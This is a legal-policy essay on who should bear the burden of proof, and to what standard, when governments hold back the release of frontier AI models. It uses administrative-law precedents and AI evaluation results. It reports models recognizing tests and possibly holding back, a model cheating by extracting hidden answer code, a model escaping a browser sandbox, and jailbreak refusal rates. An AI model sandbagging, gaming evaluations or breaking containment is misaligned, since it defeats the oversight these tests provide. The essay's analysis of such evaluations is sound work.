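In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had permanently barred a mutual fund manager from working with any investment adviser. He argued that such a severe penalty required clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court disagreed because it read the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 as requiring only a preponderance of the evidence. By the same reasoning, a permanent ban on an AI model could rest on a preponderance of the evidence, unless Congress required stronger proof.

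The severity of the penalty still mattered in Steadman's case, because the appeals court had told the SEC to explain why a lesser sanction wouldn't be enough. The SEC had to justify its choice of penalty more fully, but didn't have to meet a higher standard of proof for the violations. The EPA faced a similar demand over its asbestos ban.

These defaults apply only when a statute requires an agency to decide "on the record" after a hearing, and many agency orders need no such hearing. The FRONTIER Act provides no hearing for a final order or a renewal, so the defaults probably wouldn't apply to either. The 1946 act also exempts military and foreign affairs functions, an exception that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025) mentions in passing. If the NSA reviewed models, the government might claim that exception because the NSA is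 part of the Defense Department. Congress would be safer writing the burden of proof into an AI statute than relying on section 556(d).

### How a licensing law reverses the burden

Who counts as the proponent of an order depends on what the law allows without one. The government is the proponent if a developer may release a model unless the government stops it, but the developer is the proponent if releasing a model requires a license.

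A committee of New York lawyers noticed a problem with this in 1945, as Justice Souter recalled in his dissent in *Greenwich Collieries*. In a licensing hearing, the proponent seems to be the applicant if the agency grants the license, and the agency if it refuses.

In nuclear licensing, a company that wants to operate a reactor has to show that it will be safe. Federal law forbids anyone to run a power reactor without a license, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof* puts the burden on "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the official in charge of the hearing decides otherwise. The Commission kept this rule when it removed several neighboring ones in November 2025. Its *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* proposed changes to licensing hearings in March 2026, so the wording could still change.

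Congress could reverse the burden of proof for AI in the same way, by prohibiting release without approval, even if the bill never mentioned proof. Members who voted for it might not notice they had also decided that developers would lose when the evidence is unclear.

But an applicant's burden has limits. In *Greenwich Collieries*, the Supreme Court discussed a statement in a 1945 Senate report that an agency may not "stand mute and arbitrarily disbelieve credible evidence". Once an applicant makes a credible initial case, the agency must rebut or accept it. Under a licensing law with formal hearings, a developer with good test results shouldn't lose merely because an official still feels uneasy.

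### Suspending and debarring contractors

The federal procurement rules in part 9 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) are perhaps the clearest example of a standard of proof that rises with the length of a restriction. The government can suspend a company from winning federal contracts while investigating suspected fraud, or debar it for a period of years.

| | Suspension | Debarment |
|---|---|---|
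| Standard of proof | Adequate evidence, and a determination that immediate action is necessary | Preponderance of the evidence, unless a conviction or civil judgment already establishes the cause |
| Length | 12 months, or 18 if the Justice Department asks, unless legal proceedings have begun | Generally up to three years |
| Extension | Only within those limits | Allowed if necessary, but not solely on the original facts |

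In the FAR, adequate evidence must support a belief that a particular act or omission occurred. Under section *9.407-1 General*, officials should consider how much information they have, how credible it is, whether anything corroborates the important allegations, and what they can reasonably infer. An indictment is adequate evidence by itself. Even with adequate evidence, officials may suspend a company only if the government needs immediate protection, though they have wide discretion to decide that it does.

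The leading explanation of the standard is the D.C. Circuit's *Horne Brothers, Inc. v. Laird* (1972). The Defense Department suspended Horne Brothers, a ship repair company, in December 1971. Three weeks later, the Navy rejected its bid to repair the U.S.S. *Francis Marion*. The regulations then in force let a suspension last 18 months or more without giving the company a chance to answer the evidence.

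The court compared adequate evidence to probable cause, the standard police must meet to arrest someone. It is less than a trial requires but "more than uncorroborated suspicion or accusation". The Supreme Court has described probable cause as a reasonable ground for belief, which is why adequate evidence and "reasonable grounds" are at the same level of proof. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men in it, none of whom admitted owning it. The Supreme Court held that the police had probable cause to arrest the front-seat passenger, but declined to express the standard as a percentage.

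The judges in *Horne Brothers* accepted about a month of suspension without a hearing, comparing it to a temporary restraining order. After that, they said, a suspension is more like a preliminary injunction, and the government needs adequate evidence "that is not self-determined". The standard of proof stayed the same after the first month, but the agency could no longer be the sole judge of whether it had met that standard. The company was normally entitled to hear the charges and answer them.

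Horne Brothers lost its claim to the *Francis Marion* contract because the Navy had rejected its bid within the first month of the suspension. The suspension had lasted more than five months by the time the court ruled, and the judges left the company free to seek relief for bids it had lost later.

The court also addressed secret evidence, which matters for AI because the NSA's assessments may be classified. A sufficiently senior official could formally decide to withhold a hearing if disclosing even the basic facts would harm national security or a prosecution. The company could challenge that decision, and a judge could inspect some of the evidence in private. Anthropic had no such arrangement in June.

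#### What the contractor rules would add to an AI hold

The limit on extending a debarment may be the most useful part for an AI law to copy. An official who wants more time can't rely solely on the facts behind the original debarment. The FRONTIER Act has no such limit on renewals.

The contractor rule would be harsh if Congress copied it unchanged, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen in March can still do so in June. The extension could instead depend on new evidence or a retest of the old evidence, for instance by an outside laboratory. An agency would then have to learn something during the hold, even if it only confirmed its first result.

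The rules are also less orderly in practice than the steps in the table. The FAR's *Debarment, Suspension, and Ineligibility* excludes a company from new contracts as soon as an official proposes to debar it, before the case is proved by a preponderance of the evidence. Once the government has established a cause for debarment, the company must show that it is now a responsible contractor and that debarment isn't necessary.

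That second rule would suit AI holds quite well. The government would prove what the model did, and the developer would then prove that it had fixed the problem. In June, Anthropic knew best how its new classifier worked, so asking it to demonstrate the fix was reasonable. It was less reasonable that nobody had first proved how dangerous the flaw was.

A more basic problem is that the definition of adequate evidence concerns past events. Officials can have adequate evidence that a company forged an invoice, or that a model attacked a machine outside its practice network, but a claim that the model will cause mass casualties after release is a forecast. The FRONTIER Act borrows the phrase "adequate evidence" without explaining how to apply it to forecasts. An official could easily prove the past attack and then treat the same evidence as proof of the future disaster.

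The consequences also differ. *Debarment and Suspension from Federal Programs* (1995) notes a court's remark that a suspended contractor can, in theory, still find work outside the government, while a model under a total hold has no customers anywhere. In practice, finding outside work can be unrealistic for a contractor too. In *Art-Metal-USA, Inc. v. Solomon* (1978), a federal judge found that a company with long-established government business couldn't move to private buyers at "a moment's notice".

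These section numbers may change, because the government is rewriting the whole FAR. The proposals of June 23, 2026, listed in Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026), don't cover part 9. But two more packages were still to come, according to the White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026).

### Nuclear orders that take effect at once

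The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies the adequate evidence standard to hazards as well as to past misconduct. Under *§ 2.202 Orders* (eCFR, text in force on July 9, 2026), it can modify, suspend or revoke a license because of "potentially hazardous conditions". It can make the order effective immediately if public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or if a violation was willful.

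The company can demand a full hearing and can also ask the presiding officer to set aside the order's immediate effect in the meantime. The two sides then have different jobs:

- The company must produce evidence that the order rests on mere suspicion, unfounded allegations or error.
- The Commission's staff must persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports the order and that it needs to take effect immediately.

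The staff have five days to respond to the company's motion. The officer can hear witnesses but can't order the Commission to hand over documents. The officer must decide "expeditiously", which isn't defined as a number of days.

Asking separately whether an order should take effect immediately is useful for AI. Suppose examiners have adequate evidence that a model can find unknown flaws in hospital software. An order may not be needed tonight if the developer plans to launch in two months, but it is needed if the developer plans to publish the weights in the morning. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to address urgency separately only when skipping the initial notice to the developer.

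The nuclear rule heavily favors keeping an order in force. The presiding officer can't pause the order while considering the motion. Even if the officer decides against the staff, the order stays in force until the Commission acts. That may be wise for a reactor with a cracked pipe, but it would be harder to defend for a model whose alleged danger came from one ambiguous test, because the officials who issued the order could keep it in force after losing.

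### What due process requires of a temporary order

Congress can change the default burden of proof, but it can't remove the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court has allowed the government to restrict someone's livelihood before holding a hearing, but it has required reasonable grounds for the restriction and a hearing soon enough to matter.

In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials suspended the license of John Barchi, a harness racing trainer, for 15 days without a hearing after a laboratory found a drug in a horse he had raced. The Court held that the test result gave them sufficient grounds to suspend him before a hearing. But Barchi won because New York law didn't guarantee him a prompt hearing after the suspension began, and it gave officials another 30 days after a hearing to decide. A trainer could easily serve the whole suspension before anyone examined the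 evidence against him. The Court saw little reason for the state to delay once it had suspended him.

*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) gives a better idea of how much delay is tolerable. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) suspended James Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, after a federal grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the agency. The statute entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of asking for one, and a decision within 60 days after the hearing. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this schedule. It considered how much the delay would hurt Mallen, why the government needed the time, and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake.

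The indictment mattered to the last point because a grand jury independent of the FDIC had already found probable cause. An AI agency acting on its own test would have no comparable check. Under the FRONTIER Act, a referral from an independent verifier might partly serve the same purpose, but a developer selects and pays its verifier, and there is little experience to show how reliable verifiers will be. An agency could also have a second laboratory repeat the key test before imposing a long hold.

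The FRONTIER Act's provisional order would probably survive a due process challenge to its timing, because the developer could get a decision within 30 days of asking, far sooner than Mallen could. Later orders look more vulnerable, because a developer facing a third renewal might have had its model kept off the market for nearly a year with only one hearing. The government could answer that the developer can sue over each renewal.

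In the 30-day example, if an official extended the hold by three weeks and the hearing took a month to arrange, the extension would end before the developer was heard, which was the problem in Barchi. A short extension can therefore escape scrutiny more easily than a long one. A law could prevent this by giving the developer a hearing before any extension took effect. The government knows from the start when the hold will end, so it can schedule the hearing in advance.

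Barchi and Mallen were both losing something they already had. A developer that needed a license to release its model might not have the same protection, because the Court generally protects a benefit only when the law entitles someone to it. If Congress gave an agency broad discretion to refuse licenses, developers could struggle to claim they were entitled to one. Congress could therefore weaken developers' procedural rights, as well as reverse the burden of proof, by requiring a license.

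### Is a hold on a model a restraint on speech?

A developer might also argue that a hold violates the First Amendment. A government order that forbids speech or publication before it happens is a prior restraint, which courts treat with great suspicion. If a hold counted as one, the government would probably bear the burden of proof regardless of what the statute said.

The main case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to get approval from a board of censors before showing a film. Freedman showed one in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state conceded that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the approval process had too few safeguards. The Court held that a censor must prove that the film is unprotected by the First Amendment. Within a short, specified time, the censor must either license the film or go to court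 to stop it. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the court must decide promptly.

Few of the 2026 proposals would meet those conditions. The FRONTIER Act leaves it to the developer to sue, while Anthropic's draft comes closer by requiring the government to go to a judge first.

#### Are a model's weights speech?

The best precedent for developers involves the same kind of law that stopped Fable 5. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government said he needed an export license. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled that his source code was speech, because programmers use source code to explain ideas. It also found that the licensing rules lacked the safeguards *Freedman* requires. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the full court decided. In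 2000 the Sixth Circuit also held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that source code can be protected speech.

Model weights are much less like an explanation. They are billions of numbers, and no programmer reads them to learn what another programmer thinks. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who examined the June order, argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. A developer could reply that people can't read a film reel either, and that the text the model produces is what matters. But a film has a fixed message that its director chose, whereas a developer doesn't know most of what its model will write. In May 2025, in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida said she wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

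Even if weights or outputs are speech, the government may be able to regulate them for what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that the code of a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs was speech. It still upheld an order against posting the program online, because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, not any idea it expressed. Such a restriction is easier to justify, but the government must still show an important interest and avoid restricting much more speech than necessary. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit scheme that ignores the content of speech doesn't need all the safeguards in *Freedman*, but does need standards clear enough for a court to review each decision.

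This reply works better for the hacking test than for the biology test. A model that breaks into a computer is acting, and causes harm without anyone having to understand a message, whereas the harm from explaining how to make a pathogen depends on someone reading and using the explanation. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted that a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups regulated speech because of its content. The Court upheld the ban, partly out of deference to the government on national security, so a hold based on biological risk might well survive too, but the government would need a stronger justification for it than for a hold based on hacking.

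The First Amendment is an uncertain basis for putting the burden of proof on the government. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to study has a better claim than one that sells access to a hosted service. No court appears to have decided either claim in a case about a pre-release hold.

### The Benzene case

An agency that bears the burden of proof can still have little to prove if the law sets no minimum level of danger. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case.

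Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the amount allowed in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency had good evidence of harm at much higher levels, but little direct evidence of harm at 10 parts per million. OSHA reasoned that nobody had found a safe level for a substance that causes cancer, so it should set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

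The Court struck down the new limit without a majority opinion. Four justices concluded that OSHA first had to find that workers faced a significant risk under the existing limit, and that a lower limit would reduce it. They put the burden on the agency to show that such a risk was "at least more likely than not". A fifth justice voted against OSHA for a different reason, concluding that Congress had delegated too much power to it.

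Under the plurality's rule, OSHA had to show that, more likely than not, the risk was significant. Justice Stevens suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, but that a one-in-a-billion chance clearly was not.

The plurality didn't require OSHA to calculate the exact probability of harm, and it let the agency use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. An AI agency could likewise make a cautious assumption about how many criminals would try to misuse a model, provided it disclosed the assumption and had some basis for it.

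OSHA's reasoning about benzene resembles the common argument that, because nobody has shown powerful AI models to be safe, the government should restrict them as far as it feasibly can. That argument would fail under the Benzene plurality's approach, which would require evidence that the particular model, released in the way proposed, posed a significant risk and that the hold would reduce it. The second requirement would make the abilities of rival models relevant, since a hold might not reduce the risk if other available models could do the same things.

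Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the plurality was asking for proof that science couldn't yet provide, and leaving workers to bear the uncertainty. Later events give his objection some force. OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, this time with estimates of the number of deaths it would prevent, so workers had waited seven years for a limit that turned out to be justified. A much shorter delay, even one of months, could make a restriction on a fast-moving technology useless.

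The case interpreted OSHA's statute, so it doesn't bind Congress. The EPA can restrict a new chemical because the agency lacks information about it, and Congress could give an AI agency the same power. But if the AI law were vague, a court might read a significant-risk requirement into it, as the plurality did with OSHA's statute.

### How much does the burden of proof change?

Under a preponderance-of-the-evidence standard, moving the burden of proof from one party to the other changes the outcome only when the chance that a model exceeds the legal risk threshold is exactly 50%. The hold stands above 50% if the government must prove that the model exceeds the threshold, and at 50% or more if the developer must prove that the model is below it.

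The standard of proof has a much larger effect. In the table, adequate evidence means 30% and clear and convincing evidence means 75%. Courts haven't adopted either figure, but both are plausible enough to show the pattern.

| Who must persuade | Standard of proof | The hold stands if *q* is |
|---|---|---|
| Government, that the model exceeds the threshold | Clear and convincing evidence | At least 75% |
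| Government | Preponderance | Above 50% |
| Government | Adequate evidence | At least 30% |
| Developer, that the model is below the threshold | Preponderance | At least 50% |
| Developer | Clear and convincing evidence | Above 25% |

A government that needs only adequate evidence of danger can stop more models than one that makes developers prove safety by a preponderance of the evidence, and nearly as many as one that makes them prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who wants a cautious law should therefore pay at least as much attention to the standard of proof as to which side carries the burden.

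These comparisons assume that the decision-maker has enough information to estimate *q*. When a test is missing, the burden of proof can still decide the case. Many tests are likely to be missing during holds on AI models, because examiners are working against a deadline and the science of testing is new.

### The case for putting the burden on the developer

A developer knows far more about its model than the government does, because it has the training data, the records of internal tests and the engineers who built the safeguards. Requiring the developer to prove safety gives it a reason to run difficult tests early and share the results. If the government has to prove danger instead, the developer may benefit from testing less thoroughly, because any worrying result could become evidence against it.

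The developer also chose to create the risk and expects to profit from it, while the people who might die in an attack can't argue at the hearing for another three weeks of testing. If someone has to bear the uncertainty for a short time, a company that can delay a launch seems better placed to do so than they are.

The argument about knowledge has exceptions. Government examiners may know more about classified hacking techniques or how foreign agencies use AI, and in the 30-day example only they can finish the biology test.

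### The case for putting the burden on the government

The EU court in Pfizer's case accepted that nobody can prove a product completely safe, and this is especially clear for AI models. A model may pass a test only because the examiners didn't try the right prompt, and someone might find that prompt the next day.

This objection defeats a demand for perfect safety, but not every burden of proof the law might place on a developer. A nuclear company has to give the Commission reasonable assurance that a reactor will adequately protect the public, and many have done so. Drug companies routinely prove that their products are safe enough to sell. Whether a developer can prove safety depends on how much risk the law allows and whether the law specifies how to measure that risk. Safety is harder to prove for AI than for reactors or drugs because experts haven't agreed on a set of tests that a reasonably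 safe model should pass. Until they do, a developer could spend months producing evidence without knowing how much is enough.

Officials may also abuse delay. When the developer carries the burden, an agency can keep a product off the market by doing nothing. It might do so because it is short of staff, is afraid of approving something that later goes wrong, or wants to punish a company that has criticized the president or help a competitor. Critics rarely see the harm from holding a model back, such as a hospital fixing its software later than it otherwise would have, though they can see the victims of a model that the government released too early.

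Putting the burden of proof on the government makes it explain its decision, but doesn't prevent every kind of delay. A developer can benefit from handing over its records late and then complaining that officials haven't proved anything. Deadlines can also limit delay by an agency that doesn't have the burden of proof.

### Could each side carry part of it?

One compromise is to make the developer produce the evidence and the government persuade the decision-maker, roughly as the nuclear rule on immediate orders does. The developer would have to hand over its test results, give examiners access to the model and explain its safeguards. The government would then have to show that the evidence met the legal standard.

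The burden can also be divided the opposite way, as in a mine safety case described in the Environmental Law Reporter (1977). The government only had to come forward with evidence, and the mine operator carried "the ultimate burden of persuasion". The court relied on a reading of the 1946 act's history that the Supreme Court rejected in *Greenwich Collieries*, but Congress could still choose that division by statute. It would suit an extreme hazard that the operator understands much better than the inspector does, but would be less suitable for a disputed AI test, because a single alarming run could shift the whole burden onto the developer before anyone had checked whether the test was faulty.

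The compromise works best when the developer has the information and the government can assess it. In the hacking test, the developer could supply logs showing why the model left its practice network. If the logs pointed to a faulty instruction, the government would have to explain why the model was still dangerous. If they showed the model planning the attack and hiding it, the government would have much of the evidence it needs.

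A duty to produce evidence works badly if the developer can ignore it without consequence. The penalty has to matter more to the developer than losing a launch date, and a fine may not be enough for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The law could instead keep the hold in place until the developer supplied the required evidence. Hawley's bill includes a similar restriction for non-compliance. Congress would need to make the agency list the required items in advance, so that officials couldn't keep adding to them.

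The case of the unfinished biology test is harder. The developer may have produced everything it has, and the government still can't make a persuasive case because its own test isn't complete. Under the strict compromise, the model goes on sale. That is fair if the agency wasted the first month, but reckless if the early results were worrying and the test needed 51 days from the start.

A missing test result could count against whichever side was responsible for it. If the developer delivered the model two weeks late, it should accept two more weeks of waiting. If the agency started late, it should have to justify any extension with the evidence it already has. If neither side was at fault, the government could get one fixed extension by showing adequate evidence of a severe danger that the test could confirm or rule out. To keep the model off the market after that, the government would have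 to persuade someone outside the agency, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the model exceeded the risk threshold.

That rule would still lead to mistakes. A dangerous model could reach the public because the decisive test took longer than expected and the agency missed its deadline. Congress could reduce that danger by setting a low risk threshold for the worst harms, so that officials would have to prove only a small chance of catastrophe. It could also limit the first release to vetted customers, which would reduce the harm from either releasing a dangerous model or restricting a safe one.

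## One set of test results judged under each standard

The rules on drug trials, chemicals, AI models and contractors can lead to different decisions about the same model. The following case, which is invented, allows a comparison. On day 30 of a hold, an official has these results:

- The examiners told the model to break into a simulated company network, and it completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs.
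- The biology test needs another three weeks and has produced no results yet.
- In some runs of the hacking test, the model wrote in its reasoning that the network was probably a test.

In the earlier 30-day example, the model attacked a machine nobody had told it to touch. Here it followed instructions, so the result shows what it can do for a user who asks, not whether it would attack anyone unprompted. The developer's own tests suggest its safeguards would stop misuse, but no outsider has repeated those tests.

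### What ten runs can show

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has produced a real result comparable to the hacking score. It finished a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI built the simulation and estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

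A model that scores 3 in 10 could have a true success rate well above or below 30%. The 95% interval, calculated by the usual exact method, runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, the model would succeed three or more times in ten runs only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, it would succeed three times or fewer about as rarely.

The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That is double the earlier version's score, but the interval for 6 of 10 is 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for the earlier score. If the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, so these two scores would be weak evidence that a model had become more dangerous.

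But the official may not need a precise rate. Three genuine successes prove that the model can complete this attack, and an attacker can keep trying. Even at a 7% success rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, though in practice a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

A developer trying to prove that its model is safe faces a harder statistical problem. If the model had failed all ten runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would still be about 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. The examiners would need 299 runs without a success to bring the bound down to 1%, since 0.99 to the 299th power is just under 0.05. If the model succeeded once, they would need 473 runs.

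AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per run. At that limit, 299 runs would use almost 30 billion tokens. An agency could afford that for a few important tests, but probably not for every test on every model.

95% confidence is a common scientific convention, but it isn't a legal standard of proof. If the examiners initially treated every success rate as equally plausible, 68 clean runs would make it more likely than not that the true rate was below 1%. A statute that required "95% confidence" would therefore demand much more than a preponderance of the evidence, perhaps without its drafters realizing it.

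### When the model recognizes the test

These calculations assume that the model would behave the same way after release, which is doubtful if it can detect when it is being tested. AISI found in April that an AI agent confined to its research platform could identify the institute by name and infer who was operating it.

Test awareness weakens reassuring results more than worrying ones. A model can't complete a 32-step attack by pretending, so the three successes still show that it can carry one out. The seven failures are less informative because the model might have held back. If it always held back when it recognized a test, even 299 runs without a completed attack would reveal little about its abilities after release.

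The effect can differ in a test of whether a model attacks without instructions. A model that thinks the network is fake might attack it because nobody could get hurt, and so look more dangerous than it is. The examiners could compare runs where the model mentioned a test with the others, but ten runs would leave very few in each group. A model might also notice the test without writing that down.

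### From a test score to real harm

The 3-in-10 score is a success rate under laboratory conditions. To turn it into a probability of catastrophe after release, the official would also need to know:

- how many people would try to use the model for a serious attack;
- how often they would get past its safeguards;
- how often the attack would work against a real, defended network;
- how often a successful attack would cause deaths or damage above the legal threshold;
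- how much of that harm would happen anyway, because attackers could use other tools.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have triggered security alerts, so AISI couldn't say for sure whether it could attack well-defended systems. The test may also understate the danger, because the model was still improving with more computing power when it reached AISI's limit. A well-funded attacker might therefore succeed more often.

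OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family, refused 59%. The share of attackers who would succeed with Astra could be higher or lower than the 8.5% of requests it didn't refuse. Attackers could try many different prompts, but OpenAI also runs filters that can catch requests the model fails to refuse.

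### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Examiners can also disagree about what counts as a success. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon" on software tasks. This is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR got three very different estimates, depending on how it scored the cheating.

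| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Changing the scoring rule raised the estimate more than 20-fold, and repeating the same tasks would not have shown which rule was right. The same problem could arise in the invented case. If one of the three attacks had worked only because the model exploited a fault in the simulation, the examiners might reduce the score to 2 of 10, or they might keep it at 3 on the reasonable view that finding such a fault is itself a form of hacking. An AI law could require the agency to publish its scoring rules before testing begins, so that nobody could choose a rule to suit the result.

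METR didn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The question that matters can therefore have a fairly clear answer even when a measurement remains unresolved. An official who wants to extend a hold because of an unresolved finding should have to say which decision the missing result would affect.

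OpenAI launched the model broadly about two weeks after METR published its estimates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the model "High", the level below Critical, for hacking and for biological and chemical risk, but below High for self-improvement.

METR's conclusion alone would be a weak basis for a government decision. OpenAI supplied some of the evidence, and its legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of that review, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. An agency would need its own access to the evidence.

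### OpenAI's "cannot rule out" test

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a company can act on an unresolved finding. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal safety policy, treats a model as Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

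On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that level for Astra, based on early tests and expert assessments. OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra reached it, but paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models intended for release. The attack on Hugging Face was one reason for the pause. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models would behave as intended. It restarted the run on August 28.

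By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of writing code to exploit known flaws, but OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra also did well on that test, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it.

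OpenAI still planned to release Astra soon, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers at first. It believed that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to allow the release. The evidence of danger had become stronger, but the company was now asking whether the safeguards would work rather than what the model could do. A law that prohibited every model with Critical abilities would have blocked the release.

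In OpenAI's safety tests based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time when OpenAI switched off its normal safeguards. Astra never tried, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs. If Astra made no attempts in 30 runs, its true rate could still be almost 10%, while with none in 300 the upper bound would be about 1%.

#### Who carries the burden under this test

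If a law let an official extend a hold whenever the government "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, the developer would in practice carry the burden of proof. The official could extend the hold without evidence that the model had the ability. To end the hold, someone would have to show that the model didn't have it, and the developer would have the strongest reason to try.

The phrase also doesn't specify the standard of proof. A strict reading of "rule out" might require near certainty. Ten failed attacks wouldn't rule out a 20% success rate with 95% confidence, and an unfinished biology test wouldn't rule out anything. If "rule out" meant only that the ability was less likely than not, the developer would have a much better chance of prevailing.

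A "cannot rule out" test works reasonably well as a trigger for temporary precautions. OpenAI tightened security 25 days before it decided that Astra was Critical, and waiting would have left a dangerous model under weaker controls. But the test is a poor basis for a prohibition, because some doubt will always remain. OpenAI also applied the test to itself, so it could choose when it had enough evidence, which a developer facing an official couldn't do.

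### The results under six standards

The table applies each standard to the invented test results, as if Congress had adapted that standard to AI models but kept its other conditions. The EU AI Act has no routine hold to extend, so in its row, an extension means a request for better safeguards.

| Standard | Could the official extend the hold? | Could the official prohibit release? |
|---|---|---|
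| Clinical hold: unreasonable and significant risk, or insufficient information | Yes, because of the biology test, if the law lists that test as required | Yes, on the same ground, after notice and the chance of a hearing |
| New chemicals: "may present" an unreasonable risk | Yes, because three completed attacks make the suspicion more than theoretical | Only if limits such as vetted access wouldn't protect people |
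| Pesticide suspension: substantial likelihood of serious harm | Probably not, because the results show an ability and not likely harm within weeks | Not under this test; a lasting ban follows a separate cancellation hearing |
| EU AI Act: "serious and substantiated concern" | Probably, but only because of the hacking test | Only if "necessary and appropriate", which is doubtful before anyone has tried milder measures |
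| FRONTIER Act: imminent catastrophic risk | Uncertain, because "material" and "imminent" are unclear | Only through repeated 90-day renewals, each with a new finding |
| Contractor suspension: adequate evidence | Yes, if the claim is that the model can complete the attack; probably not if the claim is that it will cause a catastrophe | No, because a debarment normally requires a preponderance of the evidence |

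The biology test decides the case only under the clinical hold rules. The official could also rely on it under the law on new chemicals, on the separate ground of insufficient information. Under the other standards, the official has to argue from the hacking test, which provides little information about deaths or damage.

Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act bill, an order would have to describe "with reasonable particularity" the circumstances that create the risk. An official could describe the simulated attack and explain how someone might repeat it against a hospital. Describing a danger that might appear in an unfinished test would be much harder.

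The contractor standard gives two answers because it doesn't specify whether the evidence has to show a dangerous ability or a likely catastrophe.

None of these standards clearly supports a prohibition based on the hacking test alone. The clinical hold rules come closest to allowing one, but the justification would be that information is missing. The official would have a stronger case for limiting the model to vetted customers. That limit would address the ability the examiners observed, and no one would have to predict that unrestricted release would lead to disaster.

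### If the developer carried the burden

If the developer had to show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the model did not meet each risk threshold, the answers would change most under the EU AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. The unfinished biology test can't support a concern or a finding of catastrophic risk, but it could leave the developer unable to disprove either. The official could probably extend the hold under either law, and could renew a FRONTIER Act order until the developer had better evidence. Under EU law, the developer would also have to show that milder measures than withdrawal would be enough.

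The answers under the clinical hold standard would hardly change, because missing information already counts against the company. Under the new chemicals standard, the official could still extend the hold, and a prohibition would be easier to impose because the developer would have to show that vetted access was sufficient.

Under the pesticide test, the official probably still couldn't extend the hold. The developer would only have to show that serious harm was not substantially likely within a few weeks, which might well be true even of a dangerous model. Shifting the burden of proof to the developer adds little protection when the risk threshold is so high.

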